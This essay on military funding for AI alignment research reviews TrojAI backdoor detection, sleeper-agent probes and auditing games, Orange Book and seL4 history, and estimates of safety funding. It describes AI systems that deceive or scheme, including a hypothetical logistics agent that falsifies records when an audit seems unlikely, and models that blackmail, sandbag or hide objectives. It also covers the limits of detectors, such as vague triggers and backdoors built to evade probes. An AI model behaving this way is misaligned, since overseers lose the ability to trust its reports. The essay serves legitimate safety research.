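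TrojAI's researchers also found accidental flaws, which they called "natural trojans." A model might learn to recognize cows partly by the grass they usually stand on, and then make mistakes when a cow is somewhere else. In one untampered image classifier, accuracy on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Detectors often wrongly flagged these flaws as planted backdoors.

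These natural trojans resemble the CoinRun agent's mistake. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of their methods can help find and fix safety flaws as well as sabotage. But the search for the time-of-day flaw relied on a list of possible causes, such as the hour and the cloud cover. It's much harder to list everything that might make a general-purpose agent pursue the wrong objective.

### A planted backdoor and a goal learned in training

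Suppose the logistics buyer gets agents from two vendors. A foreign spy has planted a backdoor in the first, so it diverts fuel whenever an order contains a certain sentence. Nobody has tampered with the second, but its training rewarded it for deliveries recorded as on time, and it has learned to falsify the records of late ones when an audit seems unlikely.

Both agents would probably pass ordinary tests. The testers are unlikely to type the secret sentence, and they may not convince the second agent that nobody will check its records. The best evidence may be inside the models, because the first agent must have some internal mechanism that recognizes the sentence, and the second must have one that responds to signs of an audit.

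The spy needs the backdoor to work, which gives investigators something to look for. BAIT could find the first agent's backdoor if the backdoor made the agent write the same diversion order each time. The second agent writes a different false record for each late delivery, so BAIT has no fixed response to find.

Investigators know less about the internals of models that pick up bad goals in ordinary training than about those of deliberately tampered models. TrojAI's testers made the tampered models themselves, so they could train and score detectors on examples with known answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of frontier models that picked up bad goals in ordinary training, with matching models that didn't. A detector trained only on planted backdoors might learn signs of tampering that are absent from models that weren't tampered with.

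A clean version of the second agent may not exist. The first vendor might have a copy from before the sabotage, and a comparison could reveal what the spy changed. An early enough copy of the second agent wouldn't falsify records, but it also wouldn't be much good at logistics. It would differ from the current agent in thousands of useful ways, so the bad goal would be hard to pick out.

Removing the behavior is also harder to measure. TrojAI scored repairs to tampered models with a number called fidelity:

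fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal performance kept

If a repair cut a trigger's success rate from 90 percent to 9 percent and normal accuracy from 80 percent to 76 percent, its fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The buyer can calculate this for the first agent once someone has found the trigger, but not for the second, because nobody knows how often that agent falsified records before the repair. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved even for planted backdoors.

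These two agents are extremes, and there are cases between them:

| | Appears only with a trigger | Needs no particular trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted it | Backdoor | Secret loyalty |
| It arose in training | Conditional misalignment | Wrong goal in general, as in CoinRun |

A model with a secret loyalty schemes on behalf of an attacker in many situations. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think current models aren't capable enough to do this but may soon be. They note that Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a simpler backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so intelligence agencies have good reason to worry about sabotage. If an agency funded a method for detecting secret loyalties, the method would detect one kind of scheming and might also work on a model that schemed for itself.

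*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the opposite case, where there is a trigger but no attacker. The models pick up bad behavior incidentally from their training data and show it only in certain contexts. Some common ways of correcting a model can hide its misalignment in this way instead of removing it. A search for triggers might find the problem, though an accidental trigger may be less specific than one a spy would choose.

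### How well detection transfers

The most encouraging results come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. TrojAI's testers trained probes on the program's language models, using prompts with and without the trigger for a planted response. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the response came right after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. But the testers knew the triggers, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

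Other researchers have removed part of this limitation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.99 at detecting when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, even when researchers built the probes from general examples that didn't include the trigger. That is close to what the buyer needs for the second agent. But researchers had deliberately trained these models to defect, which may have left an unusually clear signal. According to the survey, a probe may also fail on a different family of models or a backdoor designed to evade it.

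Finding an unknown trigger has proved harder. Microsoft developed a scanner that gets a model to reproduce training examples it has memorized, then looks for phrases that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that when the hidden behavior was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers.

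*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling idea behind the scanner on a vaguer trigger, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book that wouldn't have set off the behavior. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. An investigator would still have had to guess that Harry Potter was the important clue, and a condition like "an audit seems unlikely" is even vaguer.

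Finding where a model detects a trigger doesn't necessarily give control over the behavior that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoored models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain others stopped it. The researchers expect this separation of roles to hold for other backdoors, even if the locations in the model differ. An alignment researcher who found a feature that detects when an audit is unlikely might likewise have to search for a different feature that makes the agent falsify records.

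Alignment researchers, like TrojAI, have few natural test cases. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other groups try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes one game in which three of four teams found that the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. In another game, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. AuditBench requires its test models to resist direct questions, because a model that readily reveals its hidden behavior is a poor substitute for one that would conceal it.

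These games are closer to the second logistics agent because the hidden behavior is an objective instead of a fixed response, but the researchers still planted it. Much of the alignment research on hidden objectives has this weakness, so TrojAI's reliance on planted behavior is only a partial reason to dismiss its results.

### What the fields have borrowed from each other

There is good evidence that TrojAI borrowed from civilian research on AI safety. Reese and colleagues discuss the sleeper-agent experiments at length and warn that safety training may create a false sense of security. Their testers tried sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which alignment researchers also use to look for hidden objectives. They also examined a language model from an ETH Zurich competition. The organizers had planted a backdoor in the model by corrupting the human feedback used to train it.

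TrojAI researchers entered a 2024 interpretability competition. They used an image generator to try to turn the triggers they had recovered into recognizable pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. Their method had the second-highest average recognition rate of the entries. About 85 percent of people recognized a fork, but only 3 percent recognized an apple, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

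AI safety researchers' use of work from military programs is harder to document. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research and helped researchers around the world develop new methods. They also admit they had hoped to involve the research community more than they did. Banerjee and Aarne still want DARPA, IARPA or similar agencies to hire three program managers for new work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and AI control. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have moved between these military programs and alignment research.

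TrojAI's method of testing may be more useful to alignment researchers than any of its detectors. The testers kept their models secret, ran every team's software under the same conditions and published the scores. They also reran detectors on models from other rounds and found that many did much worse on unfamiliar models. Alignment researchers could test auditing methods the same way on models with hidden objectives, and find out which methods work only on the kind of model they were designed for.

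## What happened when the Pentagon tried to buy secure software

DARPA and IARPA paid for TrojAI and similar programs out of research budgets. In the 1980s, the Pentagon tried to get difficult assurance research done another way, by telling computer companies what kind of security it wanted and expecting them to develop it to win military sales. Its 1983 standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, became known as the Orange Book because of its cover. To earn the highest rating, a company had to support its claims with mathematical proof.

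*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) draws on interviews and technical reports, while *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a participant's account. Steven Lipner reviewed the standard before its release and later, as a manager at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), canceled one of the most ambitious products designed to meet it. His account is well informed, but he has a reason to defend the cancellation.

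### Why the military wanted proof

By the late 1960s, many people could use one computer at the same time from separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to use the same machines to handle both its mostly unclassified flights and its occasional secret ones, but nobody sold a computer that could reliably keep secrets from users without clearance. Teams of friendly hackers had gotten around the security controls of every system they tried. In 1972, an expert panel estimated that this problem cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

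The panel proposed sending every request for data through a small "security kernel." If engineers could check the kernel completely, the rest of the software wouldn't have to be trustworthy. The government first paid contractors to build such kernels, but the Air Force's main project ended in 1976 for lack of money. A few years later Steve Walker, a Pentagon official who had managed security research at DARPA, pushed instead for companies to build security into their ordinary products, which a new center at the National Security Agency would rate.

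### The levels from D to A1

The center's evaluators put each product into one of seven classes. The Pentagon issued the definitive edition of the criteria in December 1985, according to NIST (1985). The last column of the table totals Lipner's yearly counts, which include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
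| C1 and C2 | Users control who can see their files, and the system can keep records for an audit | 33 |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "Secret," and users can't override the rules attached to them | 28 |
| B2 | The system is based on a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | The company argues convincingly that the system's specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | The company shows this with an approved proof tool | 4 |

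The usual model, Bell–LaPadula, had two main rules. Users couldn't read anything above their clearance, and a program with access to secret data couldn't write to a less secret file. The second rule was meant to stop a Trojan horse, a program that does its visible job while secretly copying classified data to where an uncleared user can read it.

An A1 proof covered a system's design but not its code. Early drafts had included a higher class, A2, for proofs about the code, but the Pentagon dropped it because such proofs took too long. In one project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify a 10,000-line kernel, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

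Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had created a leading proof program, called this compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof," because the finished code might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the compromise. He thought proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that researchers would achieve more by looking for flaws in the design.

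### What companies built

The center's staff expected companies to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then develop B2 to A1 systems as the market grew. They called B1 "training wheels." But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

Honeywell's SCOMP received the first A1 rating in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. Honeywell therefore stopped its work on proofs and aimed for B3.

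DEC's experience is the best-documented case of a large company trying to reach A1 and giving up. DEC conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing at outside sites didn't begin until late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could get an A1 rating. Lipner canceled the project in 1990 because he thought DEC would lose money on it, though some of his colleagues believed there were enough buyers.

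By then the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. DEC had left out support for Ethernet networks to save time, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations, which made the original problem less important to them. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies, so the government was restricting the market it wanted companies to invest in.

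The military didn't buy as many of these systems as its own standard had led companies to expect. One person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened. Secure products were expensive and often out of date after years of development and evaluation, so officials had good reason to choose cheaper, newer ones. With fewer sales to cover the cost of development, the secure products became even more expensive.

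Blacker, a set of devices to secure the military's Defense Data Network, did reach A1. The System Development Corporation began developing it in 1984 and got the rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Its engineers had learned from earlier failures, in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the proofs, and the two stopped matching. This time the company taught its programmers the formal notation, and the proof team checked the code. They wrote and proved each specification about three times before they had the right amount of detail. The A1 requirement led to advances in method, but Blacker was meant for a particular military network, while DEC hoped to sell to a broad market.

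The government also tried an easier requirement. Under a 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92," agencies handling national security information were required to use C2 systems. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, and it was hard for agencies to buy a commercial system that hadn't been. C2 mostly required features that companies already knew how to build, such as control over who can open a file. Lipner thinks it's an open question whether companies would have added these features without the policy.

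### Whether the standard asked for the right thing

Even a company that met the standard might not have given the military what it needed. The Naval Research Laboratory tried handling military messages with a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. Designers had to exempt some programs from the model's rules to get any work done, and each exemption created another place where secrets could leak.

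The rules also didn't prevent some leaks. Suppose that opening an unclassified file for reading temporarily stops everyone else from changing it. A program with access to top-secret data could open and close the file in a pattern, and an uncleared program could read the pattern by checking when it could change the file. The first program would leak the data one bit at a time without breaking either rule. Researchers called these leaks covert channels and found that they couldn't remove all of them from a practical system.

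In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z," which answered any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. McLean argued that this obviously insecure system still satisfied the model's central theorem. Whether this refuted the model is disputed, but alignment researchers would recognize the problem of a system that satisfies a formal specification while defeating its purpose.

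The ratings process also took effort away from security. Evaluators asked for detailed design documents even at C2, so companies paid people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the developers. Researchers whose proof tools had the center's approval had to convert them to run on Multics, an operating system for large shared computers, while computing was moving to smaller machines. Export controls then limited who could use the tools. Walker, whose strategy had led to the standard, complained that officials were killing technologies they should have promoted.

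In the late 1990s, people who searched for security flaws found that evaluated products held up no better under attack than other products. By then governments were replacing the Orange Book with an international standard, the Common Criteria. In 2014, the American body that runs Common Criteria evaluations concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost and limited them to tests of specific features, which left the government with a narrower acceptance test than the one it had started with three decades earlier.

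### Paying for the research directly

Government agencies had also been funding proof research through grants. In the 1970s, several paid SRI to develop ways of proving that software meets its specification. SRI's largest such project began in 1973 and aimed at a "provably secure operating system." The researchers produced a 400-page specification but proved little about the code, and in 1980 they suggested that the system might be called "potentially" rather than "provably" secure. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel but never finished.

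A buyer waiting for a product would have called both projects failures, but research continued, and in 2009 researchers published a proof for seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. SCOMP's kernel had been about the same size, but its developers had verified only its design. The seL4 team proved that the code itself meets its specification, which is much of what A2 would have required. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) attributes progress in the field to faster processors, better proof software and the practice of writing code and proof together. It's hard to say how much of this progress depended on military grants, since civilian researchers and the computer industry also contributed.

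DARPA then paid to try these methods on real vehicles through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2016. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the group working on aircraft had $18 million for four and a half years. It included the seL4 researchers, Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and vehicle experts then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

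In 2013, a red team took over the original helicopter's computers and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then moved the software onto seL4, split it into isolated parts and rebuilt the most important ones. DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the new version, but the team failed. The team then received full control of the part that ran the camera, to simulate a successful hack, but couldn't get from there into the rest of the system.

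The final demonstration took place in February 2017, with people on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 researchers, reports that attacks from hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the flight.

### What the helicopter proofs covered

The proofs mainly showed that seL4 would stop one part of the software from reading or changing another part's data without permission. This let the engineers leave the camera on an ordinary Linux system that they expected to have flaws.

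*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is careful about the limits:

- The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and they didn't cover leaks through the timing of operations.
- The security analysis assumed strong encryption and left out radio jamming.
- The team wrote some of the mission software in a language that prevents certain crashes, but didn't prove that it made the right decisions.
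- The argument from the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was partly informal.

DARPA makes the bolder claim that its tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" across nearly all military systems, while the seL4 researchers write that theirs "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security." The red team's failure is strong evidence that the design worked against skilled attackers with access to the code, but that evidence doesn't cover everything the proofs left out.

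### Adoption by 2025 and 2026

Eight years after the flight, the military still made little use of these methods. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that some DARPA tools had reached military programs but others were unused. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS and by then directed DARPA's information office, blamed "learned helplessness" among officials who assumed software would always have holes. DARPA also acknowledges that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and that engineers need time to learn them.

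DARPA is now paying to overcome this reluctance. In June 2025 it announced that the Air Force would use the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, in the first of several jointly funded projects to measure how much money, time and expertise adoption takes (*Accelerating cyber resilience*, 2025). Each project will last about two years, so the Reaper results probably won't be complete until 2027. DARPA is also offering seed money to tool developers who team up with defense companies.

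Work outside that project has made some progress. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its multi-drone surveillance software unmodified on seL4, though only in a simulation that included the real hardware. The seL4 researchers report that their kernel is also used in aerospace and in internet-connected devices, so the work has reached civilian products. But at a 2025 meeting reported by Lopez, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said the department had "not fully harnessed this potential" in its own systems or those of its suppliers. In May 2026, DARPA was still asking for information on *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026).

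### What grants and purchase requirements each achieved

Grants kept people working on proofs for decades when they had nothing to sell. Purchase requirements worked best when companies already knew how to comply, as with C2. At A1, a company had to finance years of uncertain research and then hope that officials would pay extra for the result. Honeywell's 5 percent estimate shows how weak that incentive was. If Honeywell expected to sell $100 million of B3 systems, an A1 rating would have brought in at most another $5 million, and the proofs would have had to cost less than the profit on that $5 million.

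DEC's decision doesn't rule out strict requirements as a way to fund research. The Pentagon never required its offices to buy A1 systems in large numbers, so DEC was acting on a forecast of demand that turned out to be wrong. A guaranteed order might have changed its decision, and Blacker is some evidence that a company will improve its methods when it is building for a definite customer. In HACMS, by contrast, DARPA paid for the research and got a convincing result, but program offices had no obligation to use it.

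This history suggests funding alignment research through grants first and adding contract requirements later. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model has the right objective, so requiring such proof would probably lead to waivers, or to paperwork that only looks like proof. Once researchers have a test that works, a requirement could make companies use it and pay for smaller improvements. The government would also have to enforce the requirement when a cheaper or newer model failed it. That would be difficult because the Pentagon has a 30-day deadline for adopting new models, and Blacker's evaluation took five years.

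### Where AI is different

The seL4 researchers could describe what their kernel was supposed to do in rules precise enough to check against every line of code, such as "the camera can't change the flight computer's data." No one has written a comparable specification for carrying out a commander's intent, and a neural network has no lines of code that correspond to its objectives. Alignment researchers would have to solve much of the specification problem before they could start on the kind of proof that took decades for kernels.

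The isolation used in the helicopter is easier to apply to AI. If the military put its logistics agent in a compartment like the camera's, a proof could guarantee that the agent never changed the payroll system. But the agent would still need permission to ship fuel, and the kernel couldn't distinguish a sensible shipment from one that served the wrong objective. Verified isolation would be most useful for containing a model during tests or limiting it to a few tools, as researchers in AI control want to do.

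Commercial demand may be stronger for aligned AI than it was for secure software. Few companies outside defense had any use for labels such as "Secret." Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to their records, and were satisfied with roughly C-level security. But banks and armies both want AI agents they can trust, so a company could recover the cost of better alignment from more customers than DEC could have found for its kernel.

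The Pentagon has less influence over what AI companies develop than it had over computer vendors. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the US military as the world's most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward, yet Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. Frontier AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world, and the military makes up a much smaller part of their market. If an alignment requirement made a model worse for those customers, a company might sell the Pentagon a separate version or give up the contract.

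## Whether defense money adds to what others already pay

Defense money adds to alignment funding only if it pays for research that nobody else would have funded. If banks want trustworthy AI agents as much as armies do, AI companies have good reason to develop them without the Pentagon's help. Defense money also achieves little if a foundation was about to pay for the same project, or if the problem would have gone away as models improved.

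### Who pays for alignment research now

Philanthropy is the largest source with published figures, and more than half of it comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that worldwide spending on reducing AI risk was $10 million to $50 million in 2020.

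Some of Coefficient's commitments cover more than one year. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. If the average grant lasted two years, $1 billion in commitments would pay for about $500 million of work a year. Fieldbuilding also includes training courses and events as well as research.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, whose giving totals about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals include policy work and count some money twice because some funders on the list give to others. They also rely on guesses, such as $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. By November, the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants.

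Governments spend less than philanthropies. Britain's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of that money was private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from other companies and charities. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field, lists several years of government grants: $159 million from AISI, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and $20 million from the National Science Foundation. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That seems doubtful, because its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than the philanthropic funder Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone.

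| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| All funders on Manifund's list, including Coefficient | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion expected | The same, plus policy, with some double counting |
| UK Alignment Project | – | £27 million | One round of grants, partly from companies and charities |
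| AI companies' own teams | Unknown | Unknown | – |

The companies' own spending is the biggest unknown, because they don't seem to publish it. If together they employed 500 alignment researchers and spent $1 million a year on pay and computing for each, the total would be $500 million a year. Those figures are invented, and the true total could be several times higher or lower. Spending could also change quickly. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems, then disbanded the team in May 2024.

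AI Forge is small by comparison. Even 20 awards a year at its first-cycle cap would cost $30 million, less than 2 percent of Manifund's total for 2026. If only a third of that total paid for technical research, the share would be about 5 percent. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, could pay for more than 100 AI Forge projects. The program can therefore add little to total funding, so its value depends on whether it funds work that other funders neglect.

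### What businesses already want

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. The Next Web reported that he wanted an authorized person to always be able to stop a model mid-task. Security writers had already made the same comparison for models inside intelligence agencies.

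Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Rosenblatt and Berg had included reliable shutdown among the problems that "lack commercial importance", but Microsoft, which sells mostly to businesses, evidently thinks it matters commercially.

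The draft is weaker evidence about research spending. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even with a rule that models must accept shutdown, engineers still need research on how to train a model that will obey when shutdown would stop it from finishing its work. That research needs funding, and Microsoft hasn't said how much it will spend.

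Investors expect businesses to pay for some kinds of control. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million raised in 33 deals between early 2025 and early 2026, with more than half going to five companies. New Market Pitch sells reports on this market, so it has a reason to define it broadly. The companies it counts sell red-teaming, guardrails, governance tools and security platforms. A customer can use most of these products without learning anything about a model's objectives, just as the Army could buy a kill switch without learning why an agent needed one. Commercial demand may therefore leave the same gap in alignment research as military procurement.

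### What a military needs that a business doesn't

Four needs look more specific to defense, though each has a commercial counterpart.

The first is protection against determined state adversaries. Foreign intelligence services attack companies too. But a criminal who plants a backdoor in a bank's model probably wants to use it soon, whereas a hostile state might leave one unused for years and trigger it on the first day of a war. A bank can use its past losses to decide how much to spend on defense, while a military has to look for backdoors that nobody has triggered.

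The military also differs from most other buyers in that it uses AI on classified networks. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and repair faults quickly. On a classified network it may see very little, and NSPM-11 bars it from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval. The military therefore needs monitoring that its own staff can run and understand. Hospitals that keep patient data on their own computers have a milder version of this problem, because they can usually let the vendor install a repair.

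Rare catastrophes also matter more to a government than to a company, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a shipping firm worth $1 billion uses an agent with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it would pay no more than that each year to remove the risk. A government that had to bear the full cost would pay up to $50 million. The Pentagon doesn't bear every cost either, particularly when the victims are foreign civilians, but it can't limit its losses by going bankrupt.

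The last need is for behavior that depends on authorization. Businesses will pay for some of this work, since a hospital's model may tell a doctor things that it must keep from a visitor. But a military would also need to know that a model trained to deceive an enemy wouldn't deceive the military's own commanders, and commercial customers have little reason to pay for that research.

### Which safety properties improve with capability

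Some safety problems shrink as models become more capable. Companies will reduce these anyway as they compete, so a defense grant for them mostly pays for progress that would have happened without it. The "safetywashing" study by Ren and colleagues, which found that two alignment benchmarks mostly tracked capability, also tested many other safety benchmarks.

To get their capability score, they put the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models:

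capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number explained about 71 percent of the variation in the scores. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 percent as low.

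| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| Answering questions chosen to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Accurate confidence, by calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0% |
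| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study rose closely with capability. Scores on bias benchmarks mostly did not, and sycophancy got worse in more capable models. The researchers suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability more closely than tests of how it tends to behave, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

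Two measures of the same property can differ in how closely they track accuracy. The Brier score, a common way to grade a model's stated confidence, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had only 20.1 percent. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each always reports exactly that confidence. Both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score also includes the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score. If the Army used the Brier score to compare agents for Project Griffin, it might pay for better calibration and get only a more accurate model.

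Later studies mostly agree that more capable models don't automatically behave better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models say what they believe when someone pressures them to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 percent) but less honest (−59.9 percent). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions (a correlation of about 10 percent).

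The link between capability and safety is less stable for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' knowledge with how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In a group of 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it had really changed. Models with similar knowledge behaved very differently depending on who made them, so a developer's choices probably matter too.

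Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation with capability was negative. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge also resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so a low correlation with capability may partly reflect the scoring method.

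These studies offer little evidence about model transparency and trojans, two of DARPA's main interests. Ren and colleagues left both out because neither had well-established benchmarks. The studies also show only what improves as models get more capable, and companies work on some problems that don't. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, didn't improve with capability, but companies work on it because a jailbroken chatbot embarrasses them.

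Defense money is most likely to add to existing funding when a problem doesn't shrink as models become more capable and commercial customers won't pay to fix it. Sycophancy is a good candidate, because many users like a model that agrees with them, while an intelligence analyst needs one that disagrees when the analyst is wrong. Hidden objectives are another candidate if customers can't detect them.

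### Who would have paid instead

If DARPA funds a project that someone else would have paid for, that funder keeps its money. If Coefficient would have spent $1.5 million on the project, it can now spend that money on another alignment project, so the field still gains. A company might spend its savings on making models more capable, so DARPA usually wastes more when it funds work a company would have done.

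The gain is smaller if the foundation can't find another project. Coefficient says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient, says that donors hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but have few people to vet projects. It also says that a new grantmaker is expected to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, about as much as 20 AI Forge awards. Recruiters have reason to stress the shortage, but if the post is right, the field may benefit more from DARPA's program managers and reviewers than from DARPA's money.

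Small projects still struggle to get funding. One philanthropic program, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026, according to Manifund. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the program's $1 million covered only 33 projects. University researchers also have fewer places to apply than the philanthropic totals suggest. AISI had planned to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar program unlikely that year. By November, Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls on AI safety, one of which was about interpretability. AI Forge could fill some of that gap in the United States.

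The subject matter overlaps a lot, though. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Those questions are close to AI Forge's challenges on containment and steerability. UK AISI has another grant program, the Challenge Fund, which asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur". DARPA could ask the same, but applicants have little reason to admit that someone else would pay. DARPA would probably learn more by asking where else they had applied.

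Defense money could also make the field less dependent on a few donors. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been giving for a long time. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying for AI safety work, and some grantees had to return money. Another large source would make such a loss less damaging if the Pentagon's funding were steady.

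### Where the researchers would come from

Extra money produces no extra research if it only moves existing alignment researchers between projects. Suppose a $1.5 million AI Forge project employs four researchers for a year. If three of them would have worked on alignment anyway, the field gains one researcher for $1.5 million. If only one would have, it gains three, at $500,000 each.

Britain's experience suggests that government grants can attract newcomers to alignment research. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives to controlling AI, and a Stanford team that is trying to make training more predictable. They work in established university fields and might never have joined an alignment nonprofit. But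 AISI hasn't said how many applicants were new to alignment, and it didn't fund about 93 percent of them.

AI Forge should attract a similar group, since only universities and military academies can lead its projects. It probably won't draw many senior researchers away from alignment nonprofits, because Coefficient is encouraging those groups to pay higher salaries, which a one-year university grant can't easily match. It will more likely redirect professors and doctoral students who already work on machine learning, which is a gain for alignment but takes their time away from some other field.

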